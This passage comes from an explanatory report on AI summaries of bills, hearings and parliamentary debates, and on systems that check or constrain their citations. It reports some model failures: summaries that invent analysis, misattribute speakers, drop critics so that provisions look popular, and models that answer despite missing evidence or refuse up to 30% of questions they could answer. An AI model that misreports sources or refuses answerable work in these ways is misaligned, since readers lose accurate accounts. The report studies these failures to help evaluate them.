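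The related count comes from Jalocha and Michelsen's test of search on hard cross-reference questions. The result explains how a summary could lose a definition or an exception, but the test didn't measure what share of bill summaries do.

Better models are likely to reduce some of these errors more than others. A model can confuse "may" with "shall", or an authorization with an appropriation, even when it has all the text it needs, so a more careful model should make fewer of these mistakes. But even an excellent model can't reliably compare an amendment with a statute it hasn't been given.

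### LLaMandement and French amendments

In France, the government has to respond to large numbers of amendments in a short time, and officials prepare a summary of each. LLaMandement, a model that Gesnouin and colleagues described in 2024, drafts neutral summaries for the notes that ministers use in debate and for meetings between ministries. The developers fine-tuned an open model on amendments paired with summaries that officials had written, and they released the trained models and the data. Officials used LLaMandement on amendments to the 2024 finance bill.

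This training differs from CRS's use of free general products. The model learns from the examples what length, tone and level of detail its readers expect, so it should fail less often on relevance or coherence. It is less certain that the training also makes the summaries more faithful. An official who summarizes a tax amendment knows the tax code and may explain a term or a current rate that the amendment doesn't mention. A model trained to imitate those summaries may learn to add such explanations even when it lacks the current rate. The human-written news summaries that Rashkin and colleagues checked had a similar weakness.

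Gesnouin and colleagues had tax officials rate the model's summaries against human-written ones, and concluded that the model matched the robustness of a specialized legal drafter. Such ratings are good evidence that officials find the drafts usable, but weaker evidence about individual errors, because the averaging bias that Zhang and colleagues found could lead a rater to give a high mark to a summary with one wrong condition. Amendments are often so short that such an error changes their whole meaning.

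### BillSum and word overlap

Researchers who want to test a model on many bills usually use BillSum, which pairs bills with human-written summaries. Its training set has 18,949 federal bills. CRS wrote the summaries of the federal bills, and California's Legislative Counsel wrote those of the California bills, which date from the 2015–2016 session. The California bills let researchers check whether a system trained on federal bills also works on a state's bills.

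BillSum includes only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, or very roughly 800 to 3,300 words. It excludes shorter bills because their summaries often repeat most of the text, and longer ones because summarizing several large sections resembles summarizing several documents. This makes the dataset more uniform but removes many of the short bills that change only a few words of a statute, as well as the omnibus bills that people are least likely to read in full.

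The usual score for BillSum is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a model's summary shares with the reference. In its simplest form, for sequences of *n* words,

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{sequences in the reference that also appear in the summary}}{\text{all sequences in the reference}}$$

Suppose that the reference summary of the Rural Water bill reads, "Requires the Administrator to decide applications from small water systems within 30 days." It has 13 words and 12 pairs of neighboring words. Two models each write a sentence:

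| Model's sentence | Faithful on who is covered? | Single words (ROUGE-1) | Word pairs (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Requires the Administrator to decide applications from all water systems within 30 days." | no | 12/13 = 0.92 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| "The agency would have 30 days to answer requests from small water suppliers." | yes | 7/13 = 0.54 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The false sentence scores far higher because it changes only one word, while the accurate one uses different vocabulary. A model can also raise its score by copying CRS's style, in which sentences often open with a verb such as "Requires" or "Authorizes". A gain in ROUGE on BillSum may therefore mean only that a model writes more like CRS.

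The 2026 *Thomson* report used a model judge to score summaries of the same test bills. A competent judge should penalize "all water systems" and accept "suppliers", which word counts can't do. Unlike CRS's single pass rate, a separate hallucination check also distinguishes an invented provision from a clumsy sentence. But the judge still depends on an incomplete reference summary.

These grades also can't be compared with CRS's 3%, because employees in the CRS trial decided whether a summary was fit to publish, whereas the judge in *Thomson* compared summaries with references. BillSum's bills and their official summaries had also been public for years before developers trained the models of 2026. A model may therefore have learned some of the reference summaries in training, and it could do worse on a newly introduced bill than its BillSum score suggests.

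### What bill trackers claim

Commercial trackers already publish model-written summaries, often of bills that have no official one. Plural Policy gave the example of a 2023 Arkansas bill on age checks for social media, which, like most Arkansas bills, had no summary from the legislature. The model's summary describes social media companies' duties and liability but mentions no exceptions or effective date, so a reader would have to open the bill to learn whether it had any.

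Plural wrote that a new combination of models and prompts correctly identified "most of the changes" and performed significantly better than its first attempt. The company didn't give an error rate or the number of bills tested, so readers can't tell whether "most" means 60% or 95%. It acknowledged that models could still invent things and that large omnibus bills might be too difficult for them. That description was fair in 2023 but is no longer a good guide to models' limits.

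Another tracker, Bill Sponsor, warns that its AI-generated content can contain mistakes and doesn't replace reading the bill. Its page on H.R. 471, a public lands bill, also identifies the version summarized, which is the text engrossed in the House on January 23, 2025. This label is more useful than the warning because readers can use it to see whether there is a later text, while the warning doesn't help them decide which sentences to check.

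## Summaries of hearings, debates and written evidence

A hearing record keeps earlier statements alongside later ones, whereas the latest version of a bill replaces the earlier ones. A witness may say one thing in a prepared statement and something else an hour later. Other speakers contradict the witness, quote opponents and ask about hypothetical situations. A summary has to report what someone said, who said it and whether they still held that view at the end of the hearing.

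The table below uses an invented hearing on the Rural Water bill, at which a state water official testifies. Each faulty summary in the table is based on words that appear in the record, so a citation to the right page would pass a quick check.

| The record | Faulty summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her prepared statement supports a 30-day deadline. Under questioning, she says her staff could not manage less than 60. | "She supports a 30-day deadline." | She changed her position. |
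| "If Congress paid for more staff, 30 days would work." | "She said 30 days would work." | The condition is missing. |
| "Our critics say small systems can't fill in the forms. They can." | "She said small systems can't fill in the forms." | The view belongs to her opponents. |

Short answers can also lose their meaning when a transcript is split. If the official replies "Yes, in most cases", only the member's question shows what the official agreed to. A system that cuts the transcript every few hundred words can put the question in one chunk and the answer in the next, and the model may then receive the answer without the question.

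Written evidence has fewer speakers but poses similar problems, because submissions quote other people and include attachments. A summary can also be faithful to a submission that is itself wrong, such as one that made false allegations to the Australian Senate.

### Transcripts made by speech recognition

Official transcripts are slow to appear, so a summary written soon after a hearing often starts from the recording. Software transcribes the audio, and a separate step called diarization identifies which stretches of speech come from the same voice. A person or a program then matches each voice to a name.

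The usual measure of the first step is the word error rate. It compares the automatic transcript with a correct one:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words replaced by wrong ones, *D* the number left out, *I* the number added and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the water official says, "We do not support the new deadline", and the software misses "not". In a transcript of 5,000 words, that mistake reverses her position but adds only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate.

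The standard measure for speaker labels has the same weakness. It is the share of speaking time that the software missed, invented or assigned to the wrong person. A half-second "yes" credited to the wrong witness hardly affects the figure for a two-hour hearing. A low error rate on either measure is therefore only modest evidence that a summary of testimony is accurate.

A model can summarize a faulty transcript faithfully and still misreport the hearing. The tests described below used official transcripts or written submissions, so their results don't account for transcription errors. A summary made from a recording would have the kinds of errors these tests found, plus any transcription errors.

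### Reconstructing each speaker's position

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) is the largest test on parliamentary speech. It covers 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates, given by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models summarized every debate: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods on both the original multilingual transcript and the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

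The researchers wanted a score that would fall if a summary left a speaker out or gave one speaker's view to another. Comparing the whole summary with the whole debate doesn't do this well, because the right arguments can all be present under the wrong names. They scored each speaker separately instead:

1. Another model, Qwen3, receives the finished summary and a speaker's name. It extracts whatever the summary attributes to that person: the issues raised, the position taken, the arguments and the proposals. The result is a reconstruction of the speech from the summary alone.
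2. A program compares the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. BERTScore recall is high if the reconstruction covers most of the speech. BERTScore precision is high if the speech contains most of what is in the reconstruction. The main score combines the two.
3. A speaker whom the summary ignores has an empty reconstruction and a main score of 0.

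The score for a debate with *n* speeches is the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BERTScore}(\text{speech}_i,\ \text{reconstruction}_i)$$

A toy debate about office spending shows why the extra steps help. In it, John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate.

| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
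|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard measures rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's views. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, scores it near zero. Speaker-by-speaker scoring moves the paraphrase above the two bad summaries, but only by 0.05 or 0.06. The paraphrase still scores 0.21 below the faithful version, although the two differ only in wording. A low score in the real debates could therefore mean that a summary misreported a speaker or only that it rephrased the speech heavily.

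The mean score also hides omissions in a long debate. If two of three speakers score 0.77 and the third scores 0, the mean is 0.51, which matches the figure in the table. With 25 speakers, about the average for these debates, leaving one out would lower the mean only from 0.77 to 0.74. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by analyzing the scores of individual speeches.

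To check the extraction step, the researchers had three experts review 30 reconstructions, and the experts accepted 96% of Qwen3's work as accurate and complete. The researchers also had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches, and the scores correlated at 0.74 or higher for every pair of models. These checks make it unlikely that Qwen3 caused the main findings. They don't show that BERTScore is sensitive to a small but decisive error. In the toy debate, a reversed view changes most of a one-sentence speech, whereas a missing "not" in a five-minute speech would probably lower the score very little.

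### Who gets left out

When the models summarized a debate in one step, a speech's place in the debate affected how well the summary represented it. The Claude models favored early speakers, and GPT-5 did so only slightly. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late speakers and left out many of the middle speakers entirely.

The researchers then tried summarizing in stages. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings for issue, position, argument and proposal. Next, it wrote one summary for each heading, covering the whole debate. Finally, it combined those four into the debate summary. For a debate of 25 speeches, this takes 30 requests to the model instead of one.

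The table gives the expected scores for the first speech in a debate, one in the middle and the last, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
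| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

These numbers measure similarity and are useful for comparisons, but 0.42 doesn't mean that 42% of a speech came through correctly. Under Sonnet's one-step method, a speech in the middle scores well under half as much as the first one. Staging raises the middle score for every model, but it somewhat lowers the first speaker's score with GPT-5 and the Claude models. So part of the gain in fairness comes from representing early speakers less fully.

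The choice of model mattered more than the method. GPT-5 working in one step represented the middle of a debate better than any other model working in stages. Some of that lead could be due to length, since a longer summary has room for more of each speech. All five models have since been superseded, but because they differed, a legislature has reason to test the model it plans to use.

A shorter version of the staged method, which went straight from the speech summaries to the final text, made the imbalance worse in the two small models. With Phi-4, the expected score was 0.08 for a speech in the middle and 0.55 for the last one. Splitting the task into steps helped those models only when the steps included sorting material by theme.

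Adding the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary" to the one-step prompt had no significant effect on the bias by speaking order in any of the five models. With GPT-5, it also lowered the scores overall, and the expected score for a speech in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The study doesn't explain the drop, but GPT-5 may have given everyone a short, general mention where it had previously reported some speeches in detail.

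Summarizing in stages makes the original words harder to cite, an effect the study did not measure. The model writes the final text from summaries of summaries, and the quotations collected from each speech don't feed into the themes. To cite the original words, a system would have to carry a label for each speech through every stage or attach the citations afterward. ParliamentRAG, the Italian system described earlier, takes its quotations directly from the official transcript.

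#### Language and party

Speakers of languages with less text online had lower scores, although speaking order had a larger effect. The researchers ranked the languages by their number of Wikipedia articles. The language effect was clear in the Claude models, and staging mostly did not reduce it. In Phi-4 and Gemma 3, speeches in the middle of a debate already scored so low that no language effect was detectable.

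The penalty remained when the models worked from the official English translations, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. They suggest that some meaning was already lost in translation, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. But the measure may be responsible instead. In both conditions, the program compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the matching model is weaker for less common languages. It could therefore score an accurate summary of a Maltese speech below an equally accurate summary of a French one. Comparing the reconstruction with the English translation would help separate the two explanations.

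The Claude models' summaries also represented speakers from left-of-center groups more fully than speakers from other groups. Phi-4 showed the same tilt, but only once staging had stopped it from leaving out most of the debate. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what left-of-center speakers had said. The results don't indicate that the models misreported other groups more often.

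The cause is somewhat uncertain because the analysis adjusts for when a person spoke, but the published formula includes no term for the length or language of the speech, and party groups may differ in both. The researchers also gave a speaker full marks for precision if the summary never mentioned them, since it contained nothing false about them. This convention is reasonable, but it gives a high precision score to a model that omits many speakers.

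The debates date from 2005 and 2006, because the Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts after that term. They have been public for two decades, so the models may have seen some of them in training. They also consist mostly of set speeches. Committee hearings, in which members press witnesses for answers, are probably harder to summarize, but that is an inference.

### Whether the balance of argument survives

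A summary can mention every speaker and still misstate how a debate went. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, published in April 2026 by the same three researchers and Antonio Rago, tests for this by comparing how the arguments are structured in the summary and in the debate.

The method starts from the resolution under debate. Each numbered paragraph is a provision that speakers may defend or attack. A language model reads the arguments in pairs and decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or is unrelated. The result is a set of trees, with a provision at the root of each one. A program then calculates how strong each provision looks after the debate, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where arguments bear directly on a provision,

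$$\text{strength} = 0.5 + 0.5\,(S - A)$$

where *S* is the combined force of the supporting arguments and *A* that of the attacking ones. A provision starts at 0.5, and each argument has a force of 0.2 unless other arguments raise or lower it. Two arguments of 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so each extra argument adds a little less than the one before.

Suppose one speaker defends the 30-day deadline in the Rural Water bill and two criticize it. The deadline's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.36) = 0.42, which counts as net opposition. If a summary leaves out both critics, the strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. Readers would then believe that nobody opposed the deadline, even though every sentence in the summary could be accurate and correctly cited.

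The researchers scored summaries that two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, wrote of two European Parliament debates. They counted a summary as preserving the balance on a provision if the provision stayed on the same side of 0.5.

| | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions with the same balance | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
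| Provisions within 0.1 of the debate's strength | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| BERTScore, whole text | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

BERTScore is almost identical in all four columns, so it does not reflect the differences in the rows above it. Most errors in the second debate favored the resolution, since the summaries dropped arguments against it and made contested provisions look popular. A provision to continue the "Better Regulation" program had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary kept three arguments that the software had linked to the provision as support and only one against it.

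The balance figures probably overstate the problem. Many provisions had a strength very close to 0.5 in the debate, so a tiny shift could move them to the other side. Sonnet's version of the "Better Regulation" provision fails the test this way, though it is only 0.07 from the original. Haiku's score of 0% in the second row is harder to explain this way, because that test allows for small shifts.

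Noise in the links between arguments is a bigger concern. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to build the trees, and in a separate check it classified only 68% of argument pairs correctly. Human coders agreed with one another on 76.6%. Some links look doubtful, such as the one that counts a remark that "isolation is not an option" as support for the "Better Regulation" provision. With links this uncertain and only two debates scored, the percentages are rough. The gap between the two summaries on that provision is easier to check, because the researchers list the arguments in each summary that the program linked to it. Sonnet's summary has six arguments against the provision and Haiku's has one.

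### The Australian trial of 2024

In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services ran an early test on written evidence for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, summarized five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model was prompted to report mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page references and context, according to the news account quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

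Five ASIC employees scored summaries written by the model and by humans, without being told that AI was involved. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%). The model scored lower on every criterion. Three of the five assessors said afterward that they had suspected an AI trial, so the test was only partly blind, and their suspicion may have lowered some scores.

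interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* quotes many of the assessors' comments, which are more informative than the totals. In one case the model added analysis that was not in the submission, while the human summary just noted that there were no references to ASIC. In another it missed much of the commentary on ASIC, including material under the heading "corporate regulator". It also listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were the submission's own, an error that a page number alone might not expose.

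The model could not supply page references. According to Futurism, this was described in the trial's report as fixable with some work on the model. The assessors generally agreed that the summaries could create more work than they saved, partly because someone would have to check the facts.

ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, described the results to a Senate committee that May. "It wasn't misleading, but it was bland," he said. The draft report on the trial, which ASIC released later, recorded that some of the summaries contained misleading information. One assessor had written that the mistake about the attachment "may cause misunderstanding".

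The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators' Jobs Easier, For Now* quotes the report's warning that the trial tested one model at one point in time. The team had only a week to adjust the model and its prompts, and five submissions is a very small sample. The assessors also marked down summaries for being wordy or for stressing minor points, so the 47% score does not mean that about half of the statements were false.

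Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model than Llama 2, also confused who did what. The writer at interest.co.nz asked it to summarize his article about the trial. It got most things right but described Llama 2 as Amazon Web Services' model. Amazon ran the trial and Meta made Llama 2, and the article names both companies.

### Automated accounts of one hearing

At a hearing on June 25, 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried reported that fewer than 3% of machine-written bill summaries had met her agency's standards. The hearing is a convenient test case because automated accounts of it are online and the committee has published some of the exchanges word for word.

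Citizen Portal, a site that uses AI to write up public meetings, posted at least three articles about the hearing. One, *Rep. Lee presses CRS on AI* (2026), covers a committee member's questions. Govly, a service for government contractors, has an unsigned summary under the hearing's title, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). The summary reads like automated text but isn't labeled as such.

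The official sources are the Committee on House Administration's hearing notice, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), and a page of highlights that the committee published afterward. They establish four details.

| Detail | Automated account | Official record |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | "Representative J. Lee" (Citizen Portal) | Rep. Laurel Lee of Florida |
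| Witness | "he" (Citizen Portal) | Dr. Karen Donfried, a woman |
| Body | a House Administration subcommittee (Citizen Portal) | the full committee |
| Date | June 26 in the text, June 25 in the heading (Govly) | June 25 |

The quotations are much more accurate than the details around them. Citizen Portal quotes Donfried's advice to "go to CRS first" and her remark that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis for you". Both match the committee's page. A second article, the one that refers to a subcommittee, correctly reproduces a long question from Rep. Stephanie Bice but identifies Donfried only as "a CRS representative". A reader who checked these articles by searching for the quoted words would find them and might then trust the names as well.

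Naming the wrong body could send a researcher to the wrong records, because the committee has a Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation that deals with related subjects. The subcommittee held a hearing in December 2025, published as *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Committee on House Administration, 2026). The front pages of that record list Laurel Lee as the full committee's vice chair, so a program with access to the roster could have corrected "J. Lee". The other two Citizen Portal articles about the June hearing refer to a committee, which suggests that the software wrote each article separately, without comparing them.

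Govly may have used the publication date of the committee's highlights as the date of the hearing. The highlights begin with the word "Yesterday", and the Committee on House Administration's *Press Releases* (2026) dates that page June 26.

Govly also changed the meaning of the main result, as Legis1 did. It reports that models met "accuracy standards" about 3% of the time, but CRS graded the summaries on coherence, relevance and objectivity as well as accuracy.

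Some other differences may or may not be errors. Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* gives the chairman's statement as prepared, and he may have departed from it when he spoke. In it, Bryan Steil praises a tool, built by a congressman's office, that "recommends floor strategies". In Citizen Portal's *Chair urges CRS to balance bold AI innovation with impartial, trusted analysis* (2026), the tool recommends "floor staff strategies". The prepared text also refers to "responsible technology adoption", while the article quotes "responsible technological adaptation". Either speech recognition or a person reading aloud could have confused the similar-sounding "adoption" and "adaptation".

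The article and the prepared statement differ more on Steil's opinion of the tool. The article reports him "noting such internal tools raise questions for CRS and committee oversight". The prepared statement contains no such reservation and presents the tool as early proof that AI can help members. Steil may have added the remark at the hearing; otherwise, the software attributed to the chairman a doubt he had not expressed. The article has no timestamp beside the sentence, so a reader would have to listen to the opening remarks to find out.

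## System designs that prevent or catch bad citations

A system's design can make some citation errors impossible and others only less likely. ParliamentRAG, the system for the Italian Chamber of Deputies, can't misquote a transcript because its language model never writes the quotations. But it can still quote a passage that doesn't support the sentence around it.

### Quotations the model can't change

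ParliamentRAG covers 40,416 speeches given since October 2022. It splits them into 151,073 chunks and stores the position of each chunk's first and last characters in the official transcript. The search runs on a cleaned copy that omits procedural announcements, so the system also maps the cleaned text back to the original.

A user might ask for the parliamentary groups' positions on justice reform. The system then works as follows:

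1. It searches for chunks close in meaning to the question. It also searches for relevant parliamentary acts, looks up who signed them and collects those deputies' speeches.
2. It ranks the chunks by a weighted score, in which relevance counts most, and picks one leading speaker for each of the ten groups. The choice depends on signs of expertise such as profession, committee seats and past speeches.
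3. The model writes a section on each group. Wherever a quotation belongs, it inserts a placeholder containing the passage's position. If the search found nothing from a group, the section reports that.
4. The model merges the sections into one text and keeps the placeholders.
5. Ordinary software replaces each placeholder with the words at that position in the transcript.

Tritella and colleagues compared ParliamentRAG with Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents that a user supplies, on 15 policy topics. Their exact-match score is the share of quotations that appear character for character in the transcript. ParliamentRAG scored 1.00 and NotebookLM 0.95. ParliamentRAG's perfect score confirms that its copying software works, but the system's design made that result almost certain. Exact matching treats a changed comma and a missing "not" as equal failures, so the score doesn't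 show how serious NotebookLM's misquotations were.

Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, then rated the answers without knowing which system produced them. They gave 67 paired ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the averages.

| | ParliamentRAG | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| Clarity | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Relevance of quotations | 4.37 | 4.36 |
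| Source coverage | 4.64 | 4.39 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.24 | 4.27 |

No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of the experts supplied 30 of the 67 ratings, so their preferences strongly affect the results. The experts tended to prefer NotebookLM's prose, perhaps because NotebookLM used Gemini 3, a much newer model than ParliamentRAG's GPT-4o. They rated the two systems almost equally on the relevance of quotations, the quality in the table closest to support. Copying quotations exactly gave ParliamentRAG no clear advantage in relevance.

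The test also can't show which system finds better evidence. NotebookLM couldn't hold the whole record, so the researchers gave it about 300 chunks per topic. ParliamentRAG's own search had chosen the 150 relevant ones, and the other 150 were distractors from related topics.

The design guarantees only that the words inside the quotation marks match the source, although Tritella and colleagues write that it ensures verifiable evidence for all claims. In the invented hearing on the Rural Water bill, the water official says, "Our critics say small systems can't fill in the forms. They can." If a placeholder began after "say", the quotation would still get an exact-match score of 1.00, but it would present her critics' view as hers.

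Choosing one leading speaker for each group carries a similar risk, since its members may disagree. When the system finds no evidence for a group, its members may have spoken in words that the search missed.

### A guaranteed location without guaranteed support

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) extends the idea from quotations to every sentence of a summary. Its system, CAMS, summarizes several news articles at once. A model extracts short claims from each article and, for each claim, copies the words that support it. Software finds those words in the article, stores their position and drops any claim whose words it can't find. The system groups claims that state the same fact. A model then writes the summary from selected groups and ends each sentence with their labels.

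Every sentence therefore leads to a real passage, however badly the model performs. Whether the passage supports the sentence is a separate matter, and Guan lists five ways in which it may not:

- The claim misreads its passage.
- The model adds a wrong name, date or place to make the claim understandable on its own.
- The copied words also occur elsewhere, and the software finds the wrong occurrence.
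- The system groups two claims that differ slightly.
- The automatic checker at the end makes a mistake.

Repeated wording would be a particular risk in bills, where "the Administrator shall" may appear dozens of times.

Annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They found full support for 89% of CAMS's claims, 82% for a system that selects source passages before it writes, and 68% for a model that cites longer passages as it writes. Checking a claim took 9, 14 and 31 seconds respectively. Most of the time saved came from citing shorter passages, which other systems could also do.

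CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single model call and adds 65 seconds of machine time per summary. That could be worthwhile for a bill summary that staff will check line by line. But CAMS was tested only on English news articles, which don't define terms the way bills do.

Guan also tried attaching the citations after writing. This lowered citation precision only from 84% to 79% but left 11% of sentences without a citation.

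### Checking one claim at a time

Another approach is to look for bad citations after a draft is written. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that splits a finished answer into claims, each with its cited page. Models read the page both as text and as an image. A claim passes only if the cited page supports it. If the claim fails, the checker searches up to two pages on either side for support. It then keeps the claim, corrects the page number or deletes the claim. If its readings conflict sharply, it keeps the claim and flags it.

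The test of the checker used 928 claims, most of which had planted errors. The checker's corrections raised the share of sound citations from 34% to between 87% and 90%, depending on the model, and kept about 92% of the correct claims. Most real drafts would start with fewer errors, so they would have less room to improve.

A second test used 1,909 errors that models had made on their own. The checker caught 97% to 99% of them, and every error it missed was a case of partial support. Such errors, like "every application" in the summary of section 4, may be especially common in bill summaries. The checker also rejected 5% to 12% of 450 sound claims, so staff would have to deal with false alarms.

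Deleting claims is riskier for bills than for the business documents in the study. For about 31% of the misplaced citations, the right page was more than two pages from the cited one, and the checker's policy was to delete those claims even if they were true. A long bill can define a term a hundred pages before the rule that uses it, so the checker could delete an accurate sentence about the rule because its support was too far from the cited page.

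Splitting claims more finely doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers broke each claim into smaller facts and required all of them to pass, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 points, because each extra judgment was another chance to be wrong. In a bill summary, splitting could also separate a duty from its limits. "The Administrator would have to decide applications within 30 days" is false if it leaves out which systems the duty covers and when it starts, even if the original sentence stated both correctly.

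Reading the page image improved accuracy by about 2 to 6 points over the better of two text-extraction programs. An image might also help with marked-up bills, because it shows which words are struck through. That is an inference, since the test documents were mostly scanned forms, letters and reports.

### Deleting and rewriting unsupported sentences

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks statements against their cited passages before writing the final answer. The system writes a first answer from five passages, and an entailment model discards every statement that the cited passages don't support. The system then answers the question again from each useful passage separately and checks those statements too. Finally, it combines the statements that passed into one answer.

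The researchers measured citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision. Across four sets of general questions, Llama 3 8B's average rose from 44 with ordinary prompting to 56, and the other four models gained between 6 and 11 points. Part of the gain may come from the standard scoring method, which uses an entailment model, as the system itself does to filter statements.

VeriCite's better citations didn't make its answers more correct. On one dataset, removing its check lowered citation F1 from 78 to 69 but left the share of expected answers found at about 42%. On questions that needed explanations, all five models covered less of the expected content with VeriCite than with the best alternative. A bill summary is closer to an explanation than to a short factual answer, so a legislature should test for lost content as well as bad citations.

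The choice of checking model also matters. On 200 questions, citation F1 was 80 with the entailment model and 73 when Llama checked its own statements. VeriCite's last step is another weakness, because the model rewrites the approved statements and nothing checks the result. A rewrite that turned "applications from small systems" into "applications" would reach the reader. CAMS avoids this by checking the finished sentences.

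Checking and repairing works best when the system already has the right evidence. In Guan's tests, this procedure raised CAMS's citation precision from 77% to 84% and barely changed its recall. For the model that cites as it writes, it raised precision only from 59% to 64% and removed much of the content.

Deletion can also make a summary worse. If a sentence in a draft reports the start date and the funding condition but cites section 8 by mistake, deleting it raises the citation score but removes both limits from the summary.

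### Refusing to answer

When the search misses the relevant text, the model's best response may be to decline to answer. Models often answer anyway, even when told not to. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. The models answered between 40% and 99% of the questions that lacked evidence and refused up to 30% of the questions they could have answered. None had more than 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better. But *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites earlier work in which large models also tended to answer when they lacked the evidence.

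A passage can be on topic without containing the answer. Chen and colleagues use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" One relevant passage names the film's director and another mentions an award, but neither gives a date of birth.

A system that refuses only when its search scores are low will miss such cases. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) tested this kind of system on 298 federal and state tax documents. The system declines to answer if the best chunk's similarity score is below a threshold, and it rewrites any answer with a missing or badly formed citation. On 55 questions, all the citations had the right format, and 94.5% fully supported their claims. When the documents had no answer, the system correctly refused 88% of the time. These are good results on official documents, but the test was small and apparently relied on a single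 reviewer.

The water manager's question would probably pass such a threshold, because section 4 of the Rural Water bill matches it closely. The system would then answer even if its search had missed sections 2 and 9.

Chen and colleagues try to measure sufficiency directly. Their program combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small model rates them sufficient as a set. It scored a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. Despite this improvement, it would still miss many gaps.

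Refusing the whole question can also be wrong. If a system has sections 4 and 9 of a bill but not section 2, it can report the bill's start date but can't tell whether a particular town qualifies. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions they should answer only in part. It also cites research in which telling models to abstain helped when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Section 4 is misleading without its definition in section 2, because it appears complete.

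### Training models to stay with the source

Developers can also train a model to prefer faithful text. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) planted errors in good summaries and trained models to prefer the originals. The smallest model's faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.77. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, started at 0.95 and gained only 0.01. Larger models may therefore gain little from this training, at least on the kinds of errors planted in the study.

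Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, used GPT-4o to mark unfaithful words in model-written summaries of news and dialogue, then trained small models to avoid producing such words. All three training methods improved faithfulness. However, GPT-4o's labeling mistakes became part of the training data, so if it overlooked a condition missing from a summary, the trained model would learn to overlook it too.

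Training a model to cite doesn't guarantee better citations. The VeriCite study compared several methods, including APO, an earlier one that trains models to write answers with citations. APO's average citation F1 was lower than that of ordinary prompting with all five models. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it is only moderate evidence against APO.

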